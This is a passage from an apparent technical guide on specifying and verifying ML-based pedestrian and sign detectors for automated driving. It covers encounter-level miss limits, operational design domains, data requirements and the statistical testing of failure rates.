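The stop-sign example by Hawkins starts with a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, taken from a vehicle safety analysis under ISO 26262. That number and the expected number of signs over the same distance give the permissible probability of missing any one sign. The frame rate and the decision software determine how many detections the car needs per sign, which leads to the requirement to detect the sign in 95% of frames. The example does not give the permissible number of misses or the calculation, so a reader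 cannot check whether 95% is strict enough. An assessor should ask to see the number and the calculation.

### One encounter is many images

The limit of 2 in 1,000 applies to encounters, so it does not require 99.8% recall. *Recall* is the share of the objects present that a component detects, and developers usually count it over single images. Within the pilot's reserve of 8.5 metres, the camera takes about ten frames. For simplicity, we assume that one detection in those frames is enough to make the car brake.

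For the same limit per encounter, the image-level recall the detector needs depends on how strongly misses are correlated between frames. If misses were independent, the detector could miss the person in about 54% of frames and still meet the limit, because the probability of missing them in all ten would be 0.537¹⁰, or about 0.002. A recall of 46% would then be enough. At the other extreme, if a person missed in one frame were always missed in all ten, recall would have to reach 99.8%.

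A detector with higher recall can miss more encounters. Suppose one detector misses one image in five at random. Its recall is 80%, and it misses a whole encounter about once in ten million. Another detector finds everyone except people in dark clothing, whom it misses in every frame. They make up 2% of encounters, so its recall is 98%, but it misses 20 encounters in 1,000, ten times the limit. Real detectors are likely to have some repeated misses of this kind, because frames taken a twentieth of a second apart show the same person in the same clothes and light, so the tests have to count encounters.

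In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) specify a detector that processes 30 images per second and must not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame out of five. They chose this limit because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. The rule applies to a sequence of images, so a detector that always misses pedestrians in dark clothing would violate it. The 95% stop-sign requirement is weaker if engineers average it over all signs, because a detector could then miss one sign in twenty completely. However, the pedestrian rule includes no failure probability, so it does not specify how many sequences in 1,000 may violate it.

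Webinar slides from the software vendor Jama Software (2025) combine the two elements in a sample requirement that a network must not miss a nearby pedestrian twice in a row within 10⁸ hours. The rate is definite, but two frames may be the wrong threshold. In the pilot, two frames take up a tenth of a second, or 1.7 metres of the reserve, so two misses in a row would usually be harmless. The number of consecutive misses that is dangerous has to come from the braking calculation for the particular car.

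### When the driver is the fallback

The limit can be much less strict for driver assistance, where the driver has to watch the road and correct the system. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system in which a simple limiter keeps the steering force low enough for the driver to override, and the driver can deal with most of the remaining errors. They suggest that one failure to keep the lane per 1,000 hours might then be acceptable, a rate that a manufacturer can demonstrate in ordinary field tests.

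In the pilot's formula, the driver affects the probability of a collision. If an attentive driver prevented 99 out of 100 collisions that follow a missed reaction, this probability would fall from 0.5 to 0.005, and the permitted number of missed reactions would rise from 2 to 200 in 1,000. A detector that is good enough for assistance can therefore miss a hundred times too many reactions for a function that lets the driver look away. The relaxed limit depends entirely on the driver's attention, which was missing in the Tempe crash.

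For an automatic emergency brake that only assists the driver, the worked example in ISO 21448 covers unnecessary braking rather than missed objects. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the brake must not intervene unnecessarily more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The benchmark is the total distance driven in a year divided by the number of such collisions. This limit is strict in one respect, because many unnecessary interventions do no harm.

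### Who bears the risk

A positive balance is an average, so it can hide an increased risk to one group. Suppose that only one of the 150 injuries in the human benchmark happened to a person on foot, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The share of the pilot's budget for people on the carriageway is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The car could therefore injure people on foot, such as stranded motorists, five times as often as human drivers do and still cut total injuries by two thirds, with the benefit going to its occupants. To prevent this, the engineers would have to cap the share at the human rate for that group, which would tighten the limit to 0.4 missed reactions in 1,000.

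Koopman and Widen call such a shift *risk transfer* and think the public is unlikely to accept it, especially where the victims are vulnerable. They also warn of a *risk subsidy*, in which better brakes or other safety equipment make up for an automated driver that is worse than a human driving the same car. They cite an analysis estimating that early adopters of one automation feature had 11% more crashes with it on than off. For the pilot, the fair comparison is a human driving the same car with its emergency braking system enabled.

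Junietz and colleagues would set separate limits for users and for people outside the car. Users choose the function and benefit from it, so they may accept about 2 deaths per billion kilometres on a motorway. For people outside the car, the new risk should stay below 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per person and year. Because more automated cars mean more exposure, this second limit tightens as sales grow, and in Germany it becomes the stricter one at about 1.6 million cars. Johansson and Sanfridson instead set a maximum frequency for each class of harm.

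BMW's framework also sets a limit for each level of injury, and one of these can be stricter than the combined limit. In the framework's example, one in fifteen of the severe or fatal injuries is fatal. If one in ten of the pilot's collisions killed the person, the same steps applied to deaths alone would permit only about 0.7 missed reactions in 1,000. The running example uses the combined limit of 2 in 1,000, but a real project would have to meet the strictest limit.

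Researchers also disagree about whether a higher risk now is acceptable in return for a lower risk later. Junietz and colleagues would let automated cars add about 23 fatal accidents a year on German motorways at first, provided that they later become much safer than human drivers. They point to aviation, where each new generation of aircraft began with a higher rate of fatal accidents than was usual at the time and had the lowest rate after five to ten years. Koopman and Widen consider it ethically controversial to expose today's road users to more risk for the sake of future ones. The aviation figures show that an early increase in fatal accidents can be temporary, but not whether bystanders should have to bear it.

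### How far the limit can move

The limit is only as good as the figures that go into it. It is inversely proportional to the encounter rate, which is hard to measure because people seldom walk on motorways. With everything else in the example unchanged, the limit moves as follows:

| One person on the carriageway per | Permitted missed reactions in 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| 400,000 hours | 8 |
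| 100,000 hours | 2 |
| 25,000 hours | 0.5 |
| 10,000 hours | 0.2 |

Suppose the engineers found one such person in 200,000 hours of fleet recordings. The framework's cautious estimate adds one to the count, giving 2 / 200,000, or the rate of one per 100,000 hours used here. But at the usual 95% confidence level, one sighting is also compatible with a true rate as high as one per 36,000 hours. The limit would then be about 0.7 in 1,000, and the detector with 1.9 in 1,000 would fail. The formula in ISO 21448 does not account for such confidence levels, as Betschinske and colleagues note, so engineers have to add them or choose each input cautiously.

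Multiplying averages can also mislead when one circumstance affects several factors. Speed does this, because a faster car has less time to detect the person and hits them harder. Suppose half of the encounters happen at low speed, where the detector misses 1 in 1,000 people and 5% of misses lead to a severe injury. In the other half, at high speed, it misses 3 in 1,000 and 45% of misses lead to a severe injury. The averages are 2 misses in 1,000 and a 25% chance of severe injury per miss, as in the example. But the true injury rate is 7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, 40% over budget, because the detector misses more people at high speed, where a miss is more likely to injure them severely.

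Werling and colleagues found the same effect in their example of a stationary vehicle that partly blocks the lane. Higher speed went with shorter detection distances and longer braking distances, and in their simulation the estimated risk from this scenario alone was more than seven times the human rate for all hazards combined. They recommend using cautious inputs, modelling in more detail or dividing the scenario into narrower ones. For the pilot, separate limits for slow and fast encounters would reveal a detector that meets the limit on average but fails at 60 km/h.

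## Specifying behaviour that cannot be fully written down

The limit of 2 missed reactions in 1,000 encounters sets how often the traffic-jam pilot may fail, but it does not define what counts as an encounter with a person. Engineers have to decide whether to include someone half out of a car door, or a mechanic whose legs stick out from under a van. No definition of "person" settles all such cases in advance. Engineers can still reduce the uncertainty before training by describing the conditions of use more exactly, stating properties the detector must have however "person" is defined, giving the detector an easier task or setting requirements for the data.

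### Describing the conditions of use

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) defines a hierarchy of terms for operating conditions and a format for writing an ODD with them. Shakeri (2024) describes the top level as consisting of scenery (such as zones and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and illumination) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the car itself). The standard does not cover test procedures for these conditions or how to monitor them during driving.

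ASAM (2025), an association that publishes data formats for vehicle development, released OpenODD, a machine-readable counterpart to ISO 34503, in April 2025. ASAM describes ISO 34503 as structured language for human readers, whereas OpenODD is mainly for computers and requires measurable conditions. Engineers build a description from rules that include or exclude conditions, and can store it as a spreadsheet or a text file. In the pilot's ODD, "light rain" might become "at most 2.5 millimetres an hour" (an invented figure). Measurable conditions also make datasets easier to check. According to *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation*, existing definitions are often so ambiguous that engineers can hardly check whether a dataset contains the conditions they describe.

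A precise description of the operational design domain (ODD) can still omit a condition, such as a film of salt on the windscreen, so the engineers have to decide whether unlisted conditions fall inside or outside the ODD. If they fall outside, the driving system must notice the salt and hand control to the driver. Otherwise, the detector has to work despite the salt, although nobody collected images of it. Excluding unlisted conditions is more cautious, but only if the car can recognise them.

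A list of conditions also doesn't show how often each one occurs, and a change in the share of encounters at night can by itself double the detector's failure rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) adds these frequencies for a simplified railway example. It describes the line, its surroundings, the weather and the other actors as a graph in which conditions in one area can change the probabilities in another.

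### From conditions to behaviour

An ODD description defines where a car may drive but not what it must do there. To fill this gap, *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) catalogues 21 behaviours for motorways, cities and freight hubs. Its unit of specification, the *behavioural competency*, combines a behaviour with its conditions and a criterion for success. One example is a lane change in rain at 105 km/h with a target gap of two seconds.

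Each entry lists what triggers the behaviour, when it begins and ends, which objects and events the car has to detect, how to measure success and how the ODD changes the requirement. For example, the minimum gaps for a lane change are larger in rain, fog or darkness. Combining the entries with the ranges in the ODD produces families of test scenarios.

The catalogue also shows how this process can leave a gap. Its motorway domain is based on the assumption that all other road users are in vehicles, and avoiding people on foot appears only in the city domain. An engineer who copied the motorway list for the traffic-jam pilot would find "emergency braking response" but no entry for people who get out of their cars. Shinde and colleagues call the list illustrative and incomplete, and any such list can omit situations that its writers did not foresee.

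### Causal models of the domain

Some researchers also want the description to include causes, so that a condition enters the ODD because it can lead to harm. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (2025) selects conditions by analysing hazards and their causes, and its formal ODD has a "trigger" relation that links an event to the hazardous event it causes. In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) combine fixed constraints, probabilities and causal links in one model. They derive safety requirements from this model and propose it as a way to close the semantic gap between intention and specification.

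*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) uses illustrative figures to show why the direction of cause and effect matters. The detector in its example misses 5.5% of objects, and it misses fewer when the objects are bright. However, the weather affects both the brightness and the detector, and with the mix of weather held constant, high brightness makes detection worse. An engineer who relied on the correlation might add software that brightens every image, which would raise the miss rate slightly, to 5.66%. Shifting the images towards medium brightness would lower it slightly, to 5.39%.

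The second example compares a causal model with a fault tree, the usual diagram for tracing a failure back to its causes. A system with two sensors has trouble with dense traffic, distant objects, small objects and occlusion. The fault tree treats these conditions as independent and implies that the system would never miss anything if traffic were never dense. The causal model allows for dense traffic hiding objects and for sensors failing for other reasons. In that model, misses are only 3.6 times rarer without dense traffic. A team that trusted the fault tree might restrict the function to light traffic and greatly overestimate how much this would reduce misses.

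Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the causal links and to estimate only the probabilities from data. Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Causal models for specifying requirements in industrial ML-based software* that data alone are not enough, because several different causal graphs can fit the same data equally well. They treat the graph as part of the requirements because it shows which data the engineers need and which relationships the model should learn. In their case study at Siemens, the method appeared to improve the performance and robustness of a model that finds anomalies in electrical switchgear, which is a much more closed environment than a motorway. A causal graph drawn by experts will also omit whatever they forget, such as people leaving their cars in a traffic jam.

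### Properties that hold without a definition

ISO 26262 assumes a complete specification of what each piece of software must do. For trained components, Salay and Czarnecki instead require the strongest *partial specification* that the engineers can write and a specification of the dataset. A partial specification is a constraint that every input-output pair must satisfy but that does not fully determine the output. The table shows some forms of partial specification, adapted to the pilot.

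| Form | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient condition | An upright figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is a person | People who are sitting, lying or partly hidden |
| Necessary condition | A person is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall | Which of the smaller objects are people |
| Invariant | A person remains a person when moved elsewhere in the image | Whether the first answer was right |
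| Equivariant | If the image shifts by ten pixels, so does the box around the person | Whether the box was right to begin with |
| Probabilistic constraint | The heights of detected people follow a known distribution | Any single detection |
| Constraint from context | A figure in a shop window does not count, because it may be a mannequin | People in unexpected places |

In the notation of the safety contract, an invariant requires M(g(i)) = M(i) for every input i, where g is a change to the input. An equivariant requires M(g(i)) = g′(M(i)), where g′ is the matching change to the output.

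The sufficient condition defines a person through "head", "torso" and "leg", but nobody can fully define these body parts in terms of pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the *grounding problem*. They suggest a description closer to the image, such as a wire-frame figure that software can fit to the pixels. Such a figure still needs some training from examples, but people can inspect it and judge what it would accept.

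Engineers can use a partial specification to find invalid training data, choose a type of model, penalise violations during training, test the finished model and check its outputs on the road. Invariants are particularly easy to test because they need no labels. The pilot's engineers could shift a million unlabelled frames by a few pixels and count how often the detector's output changes. But a detector that never reports a person satisfies every invariant, so these tests can supplement a requirement on missed people but not replace it.

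### What human observers can still recognise

An invariant also needs a limit. "Darkening the image must not change the answer" is reasonable for a slight change but absurd for a black image. Engineers can set the limit by testing how much an image can change before people no longer recognise what is in it.

For the pilot, developers might darken images of people on a carriageway in ten steps and show each image to a group of observers for half a second. If nearly all the observers can still find the person at every step up to the sixth, the requirement would be that the detector misses no more people at the sixth step than in the original images. Nobody has to define "person", because the observers apply the concept themselves.

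Hawkins requires the stop-sign detector to perform no worse in fog than a competent human driver. The test adds artificial haze to the images, and the selected model meets its performance requirement up to a haze setting of 0.5. This is only a setting in the image-processing software, so to compare the model with a driver, engineers would need to know how well people recognise signs in the same images.

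A requirement based only on what people recognise is weakest where people see badly. Drivers can overlook someone in dark clothing on an unlit motorway, so the requirement would allow the detector to miss that person too. The human threshold also depends on who the observers are, since people who sit at a screen and know they are looking for a person will probably do better than tired drivers. The pilot's engineers should therefore keep the limit of 2 in 1,000 for all encounters and use the human threshold as an additional requirement, to identify a detector that fails after a change people hardly notice.

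### Detecting any obstacle

Engineers can also avoid defining a person by specifying a simpler task. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a planner that only has to avoid collisions may not need to recognise pedestrians. Separating objects from empty road may be enough. Engineers would then not have to decide whether the mechanic under the van counts as a person, because the car must avoid the van anyway. They might be able to specify this simpler task completely, and conventional software could then perform it alongside the trained detector.

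The drawback is unnecessary braking for plastic bags, cardboard boxes and clouds of spray. The pilot may make at most one unnecessary emergency stop in 200,000 hours. If it met a harmless object in its lane once every 1,000 hours and braked hard each time, it would make 200 times as many unnecessary stops as the limit allows.

Raising the minimum object height from 20 to 50 centimetres would reduce the number of stops, but the car would also ignore a person lying on the road. Braking earlier and more gently is safer. To stop from 60 km/h for an object at 40 metres, the car has to brake at 4.4 m/s² after its half-second delay. At 80 metres, 1.9 m/s² is enough. If only one gentle stop in 1,000 led to a rear-end collision, instead of one in five, the injury budget would allow a stop every 1,000 hours. However, the sensors would have to find every obstacle at twice the distance.

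The simpler task also discards information that the planner may need, such as whether an object at the edge of the lane is a traffic cone or a person who may step into it. In the Tempe crash, the system treated any object in the class "other" as stationary. An obstacle detector can ensure that the car does not drive into something already in its path, but the pilot still needs the trained component to anticipate what people will do.

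### Data requirements in the stop-sign example

The model has to learn from the data whatever the written requirements leave out. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the data as an encoding of the specification. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers must be able to trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement. The final draft of the standard has a separate clause on data, with steps from safety analysis and requirements to verification and maintenance of the dataset. Hawkins's stop-sign example follows such a trace from beginning to end.

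It starts with three safety requirements that the vehicle analysis assigns to the detector:

- *SR1*: detect a stop sign within 80 metres on the planned path in 95% of frames.
- *SR2*: report a stop sign where there is none in less than 1% of frames, in the clearer wording by Paterson and colleagues.
- *SR3*: place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

SR2 is more lenient for a single frame than it looks. With a camera that takes 20 frames per second, as in the pilot, a rate of 1% would mean one false sign every five seconds. The rest of the car has to discard these reports, for example by checking whether a stop sign is likely at that location. Requiring several detections in a row removes errors that occur at random, but it helps little against an advertising board that looks like a stop sign in every frame.

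#### From safety requirements to a score

The next step is to translate all three into a measure that developers can use for training and testing. The first machine-learning requirement, MLR1, is a *mean average precision* of at least 0.90 for stop signs. This score combines recall, precision (the share of reports that are correct) and the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. MLR2 requires the same score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

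This translation can let through a detector that misses too many signs. For a single class, average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A detector that finds 90% of the signs and never raises a false alarm scores 0.90, so it meets MLR1 but violates SR1, which requires it to find 95%. Hawkins warns that engineers must understand how each measure affects the combined score. A separate limit for each measure would be safer.

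For the position requirement, engineers in both versions of the example must show that any box overlap that fails to meet the required score also violates the 1.2-metre limit. This would show that the score is not needlessly strict. For safety, they need to show the converse, that every position error above 1.2 metres also fails to meet the required score.

#### From the score to the images

The five data requirements below cover relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. The developers used about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of traffic sign, for a car that will drive in Britain. The last column lists questions an assessor could still ask.

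| Data requirement | Check in the example | Question for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: images represent those from the car's camera | A different camera, but with comparable performance and the same resolution | Do the mounting position and the side of the road match? |
| DR2: only signs found on UK roads | Staff removed irrelevant German signs | Which British signs are missing from the German images? |
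| DR3: the box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained annotators and random samples | Do annotators agree on where a hidden edge lies? |
| DR4: equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations | Fewer speed-limit signs, and rare wildlife warnings merged into one class | Does the car ever need to tell those warnings apart? |
| DR5: every viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 | Synthetic images to make up for too little heavy rain | Does the model react to synthetic rain as it does to real rain? |

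DR5 is far more demanding than it looks. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and light, obscuration and damage have three, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, that makes 74,304 cases, more than the number of images. DR5 covers only "viable" combinations, which excludes some of these cases, but somebody has to decide which combinations cannot occur, and a wrong decision creates a new specification gap.

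Using equal numbers of examples for every sign also conflicts with Salay and Czarnecki's advice to represent riskier inputs better so that the model makes fewer errors on them. For example, missing a stop sign is usually more dangerous than missing a deer warning.

The final verification data must also be independent. The developers set aside 20% of the images in each class for their own tests, but people outside the development team create the verification data. They include more images from the extremes of each range and more combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. They do not balance the classes in the way the developers do.

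Development of the stop-sign detector started from a network already used in an autonomous truck, because this reduces the cost of training. The images used to train that network therefore influenced the detector, but the five checks apply only to the new images. An assessor should also ask for the history of the earlier dataset.

For the traffic-jam pilot, a trace of the same kind might link the limit of 2 missed reactions in 1,000 to the requirement to report people at 40 metres by night, and link that in turn to a required number of recorded encounters with people in dark clothing on unlit stretches. If an engineer later deletes some of those recordings as duplicates, the trace shows which safety requirement has lost supporting data.

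### How a gap shows itself

Annotators are often the first to notice a gap in the guideline, such as how to label a person half out of a car door. The pattern of their disagreements helps to distinguish a gap from carelessness. If two annotators disagree about 1% of all boxes but about 40% of the people in open car doors, the guideline probably does not cover that case, because careless mistakes would be spread more evenly.

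Test errors can also cluster in a group that nobody has named. Suppose the detector reports a person late or never in 19 of 10,000 encounters, or 1.9 in 1,000, which is just within the limit. An engineer reviews the 19 recordings and finds that 8 show someone wrapped in a blanket. If the whole test includes only 100 such people, the detector fails for 80 in 1,000 of them and about 1.1 in 1,000 of everyone else. "Person in a blanket" then has to become its own category in the requirements and the data. Otherwise the problem stays hidden in the average, and a cold winter with long traffic jams could put enough people in blankets to push the overall rate over the limit.

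After release, a field report may match no requirement. For example, a police officer stands in the lane and waves traffic past an accident. The pilot detects the officer and stops as specified, which blocks the road. Under ISO/PAS 8800, each refined safety requirement must trace back to an assigned requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a known cause of failure. Engineers can also follow these links in the opposite direction, starting from a field report. If the report matches none of these four items, the problem is a gap in the specification rather than a detector error.

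All of these signs, including disagreement between annotators, can appear only if the case occurs in the images, in the tests or in the field.

### Networks that map sensor data to a path

Some driving systems replace the chain of detector, object database and planner with a single network that turns sensor data directly into a path. The safety contract still applies to such an *end-to-end* model, but M(i) is a path instead of a list of objects.

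Many component requirements cannot be applied to an end-to-end network. The pilot's detector must report people at a stated distance and accuracy, but an end-to-end network need not report them at all. Without those reports, recall and the number of detections per encounter cannot be measured, and the rules for drawing boxes do not apply. Developers can add a detection output for testing, but a good score on that output does not prove that the network uses this information to choose the path.

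If the network learns by imitating human drivers, their recorded driving, including late braking and speeding, becomes the specification. The recordings would also contain very few examples of the situations the pilot most needs to learn. At one person on the carriageway per 100,000 hours, a million hours of driving in traffic jams would include about ten such encounters.

Using an end-to-end network also removes some opportunities for error. Several of the specification gaps in the Tempe crash were in hand-written rules that connected the classifier to the planner, and an end-to-end network has no such rules. But when the network makes a comparable mistake, engineers cannot fix it by finding and correcting a rule.

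#### What remains at the level of the vehicle

Limits on what the car does, including the pilot's limits on missed reactions and unnecessary emergency stops, still apply whatever software produces the path. The catalogue by Shinde and colleagues is not specific to end-to-end models, but it is useful here because some of its measures, such as violations of a safe distance, need no data from inside the driving system.

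Partial specifications can also constrain the car's path. Changing the colour of a person's coat should not move the stopping point by more than, say, half a metre, and adding a person to the lane should never make the car go faster. Engineers can test both properties in simulation without knowing how the network represents people.

*When and How Severely* (2026) sets such limits for a *vision-language-action model*, a network that processes images and language and chooses actions. The paper allows a different amount of sensor noise in each of six driving scenarios, because a single limit for all of them was needlessly strict in four. It also caps the share of severe deviations, because two kinds of noise can produce the same average error in the path even if one causes mostly slight deviations and the other mostly severe ones. It arranges these limits as a goal, a strategy and evidence under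 ISO 21448. Engineers can test the resulting vehicle-level specification, but it covers only one triggering condition, sensor noise, and does not address situations such as a person between two lorries.

#### Developers and critics

Shinde and colleagues, of the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, used their catalogue in a planner that optimises the path while enforcing explicit rules of behaviour. They argue that safety cases need this layer of specification alongside the existing standards. Paterson and colleagues limit their assurance method mainly to conventional trained components, such as image classifiers, and exclude generative models, such as large language models. An engineer who wants to apply their chain of requirements to a vision-language-action model therefore has to justify each step anew.

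*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that two common remedies have limits. Safety filters, which block dangerous actions, provide only local protection. A *world model*, a network that learns from video to predict how its surroundings will change, can help with planning, but images alone are unlikely to teach it everything it needs, because predicting the effects of an action also requires knowledge of physical properties and causal relationships. The paper concludes that developers still need structured knowledge of the physical and social environment.

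Researchers at the University of York ask how anyone could know that a system's internal model is adequate for a safety argument. The model would have to represent the assumptions, uncertainties, causal relationships and operational limits on which the safety claims depend. In the pilot's case, the engineers would have to show that, before anyone is visible, the network allows for a person stepping out between two lorries. Slowing down beside standing lorries would be some evidence of this, and the engineers can write that behaviour into the vehicle's requirements even if they cannot interpret the network.

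## Measuring performance and the doubt in the measurement

The traffic-jam pilot may miss at most 2 people in 1,000 encounters. Suppose its engineers stage 1,500 encounters on a closed stretch of motorway, with dummies in different clothes and positions, and the detector reports every dummy in time. The measured failure rate is zero, but the true rate almost certainly is not. The engineers have to work out how high the true rate could be given this result. They also have to ask whether the dummies, labels and test conditions are good enough for the calculation to be valid.

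### How many encounters the limit requires

The simplest model treats the encounters as independent trials with the same unknown probability p of a miss. The number of misses in n encounters then follows the *binomial distribution*, and the probability of no miss at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a detector exactly at the limit, this is 0.998ⁿ. The engineers need enough encounters to make such a lucky result unlikely, and by convention "unlikely" means 5%:

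**0.998ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.998 = 1,496.4**

A test of 1,497 encounters without a miss supports a miss rate of at most 2 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the engineers would need 2,301 encounters without a miss.

One miss changes the result considerably. With 1 miss in 1,500 encounters, the true rate could be as high as 3.2 in 1,000 at the same confidence level. To support the limit despite one miss, the engineers have to make the combined probability of no miss and one miss small enough:

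**0.998ⁿ + n × 0.002 × 0.998ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05**

A test that allows no misses takes 1,497 encounters, and one that allows a single miss takes 2,371. The engineers should choose between the two plans before they start. If they plan 1,497 encounters and extend the test to 2,371 only after a miss, a detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit passes in about 7.6% of cases instead of 5%.

| Misses in the test | Encounters needed | Measured rate per 1,000 |
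|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,497 | 0 |
| 1 | 2,371 | 0.4 |
| 2 | about 3,150 | 0.6 |
| 5 | about 5,250 | 1.0 |
| 10 | about 8,480 | 1.2 |

A detector has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. The invented detector with 1.9 misses in 1,000 meets the limit, but it would have only about a 6% chance of completing 1,497 encounters without a miss. Distinguishing its miss rate from 2 in 1,000 would take around half a million encounters. A detector with 0.2 misses in 1,000 would pass the 1,497-encounter test about three times in four, so the developers should aim for about a tenth of the permitted rate.

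Another way to answer the same question is with the *Beta distribution*, which shows how plausible each possible success rate is after the test. Herd and Burton use the form Beta(r + 1, s + 1) for r successes and s failures, which treats all rates as equally likely before the first trial. After 1,497 successes and no failure, the probability that the miss rate exceeds 2 in 1,000 is 0.998¹⁴⁹⁸, or just under 5%. The two methods agree here because there is plenty of data. With only 20 encounters, the starting assumption would affect the result considerably.

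### Testing the whole car

For collisions per kilometre, the *Poisson distribution* replaces the binomial, and the collision-free distance has to be about three times the claimed average distance between collisions. To support a claim of 3.85 million kilometres between collisions at 95% confidence, a car has to drive about 11.6 million kilometres without a collision. At an average of 60 km/h, that is 22 years of non-stop driving.

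The pilot's limit corresponds to one missed reaction in 50 million hours, so the engineers would have to record even more driving, 150 million hours in traffic jams without a missed reaction. At one person on the carriageway per 100,000 hours, those hours would contain the same 1,500 encounters. The engineers could stage the encounters instead of waiting for them, but they would then have to choose which encounters to test the detector on, and the result would depend on how well they chose.

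The example in ISO 21448 also uses the Poisson model. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the model assumes that events occur independently and practically never coincide, and that their expected number is proportional to the distance driven. A fleet that drives through a week of fog violates these assumptions, because the event rate rises that week and many cars may fail for the same reason.

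Betschinske and colleagues also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving systems. The draft suggests that a system that lets the driver look away needs a similar amount of test driving to current systems that the driver supervises. But the usual method of deriving the test distance gives one that is too long to drive in practice for the more automated system. The amount of driving the draft suggests therefore cannot statistically support the claim that the system is safe, and other evidence is needed. Betschinske and colleagues found missing links or other substantial shortcomings in every method they reviewed for reducing test driving, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

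### Estimating collisions from near misses

Engineers can use *extreme value theory* to estimate how often collisions will happen from near misses, which are much more frequent. They record a measure of threat, keep the readings above a high threshold, fit a curve to them and extend the curve to the point of collision. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) uses the *brake threat number*, which is the braking a car needs divided by the braking it can achieve. Above 1, braking alone cannot prevent the collision. The paper applies the method to field data from Volvo cars and obtains a mean time between failures with a confidence interval.

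There is some evidence that the method works for rear-end collisions. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson) reports a field test over 250,000 kilometres, about a fiftieth of the 11.6 million kilometres above, in which the estimates were reasonable in comparison with crash statistics.

The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve, as an invented example shows. Suppose a car's brake threat number exceeds 0.6 once every 100 hours, and the engineers have 10,000 hours of data, with about 100 such readings. The usual formula for the share of these readings that also exceed 1 is

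**(1 + ξ × 0.4 / σ)^(−1/ξ)**

where σ is the scale of the curve and ξ its shape. With σ = 0.04 and ξ close to 0, one reading in 22,000 exceeds 1, which means one collision in 2.2 million hours. With ξ = 0.1, it is one reading in 1,024, or one collision in about 100,000 hours. A hundred readings can hardly distinguish these two values of ξ, although the collision rates differ by a factor of more than 20. The choice of threat measure matters as well. Åsljung and Fredriksson, in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, found that it has a significant effect on the conclusions.

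*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes studies that estimated crash risk on six urban road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles from the perception data of automated vehicles. The method would have a more basic weakness if the pilot's engineers applied it to the person detector's own detections, because a person the detector never reported would produce no high threat reading, however close the car came. The near misses would include late braking for people the car had detected but would leave out close passes by people it had missed, which are the cases the engineers most need to count.

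### Subjective Logic

The 95% in these calculations covers only the luck of the draw. It takes for granted that the labels are correct and that the test resembles the road. *Subjective Logic* is a calculus that lets engineers add doubts of this kind to a test result. It describes a claim, such as "the detector reports the person in time", by an *opinion* with four parts:

- *Belief* b is the weight of the evidence for the claim.
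- *Disbelief* d is the weight of the evidence against it.
- *Uncertainty* u is the weight that no evidence has yet claimed. The three add up to 1.
- The *base rate* a is the probability that one would assume without any evidence, often 0.5.

From r successes and s failures, the first three parts follow as

**b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W)**

where W, usually 2, determines how quickly evidence displaces uncertainty. The expected success rate is b + a × u. Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, and with a = 0.5 and W = 2 it is the same Beta(r + 1, s + 1) as before. After 1,497 encounters without a miss, the pilot's opinion is b = 0.9987, d = 0 and u = 0.0013, and the expected miss rate is half of u, or 0.67 in 1,000.

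*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) gives the example of a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. The detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. The resulting opinion has belief b = 0.9558, disbelief d = 0.0434 and uncertainty u = 0.0008. The uncertainty is so low because the test contained many cones, but it does not account for the quality of the data. Herd and Heinemann therefore added uncertainty by hand to allow for what they did not know about that quality.

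### Correcting a measured recall

Such a correction can change whether a component is judged to meet its requirement. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) gives an example that draws on a method proposed in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024). A component has to achieve a recall of 98%. It passes 39,800 test cases and fails 200, so its measured recall is 99.5%. With 40,000 cases, chance has little effect on this figure, and the lower end of the 95% interval is still about 99.4%.

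The correction adds doubts about the labels and the representativeness of the test data. In a check of 1,000 labels, 997 were correct, and representativeness is put at 99.5%. With both doubts included, the expected recall falls to 98.76%, and its lower bound drops below the 98% target. A rough hand calculation gives nearly the same expected value: 0.995 × 0.997 × 0.995 = 0.987. This product counts every wrong label and every unrepresentative case as a miss.

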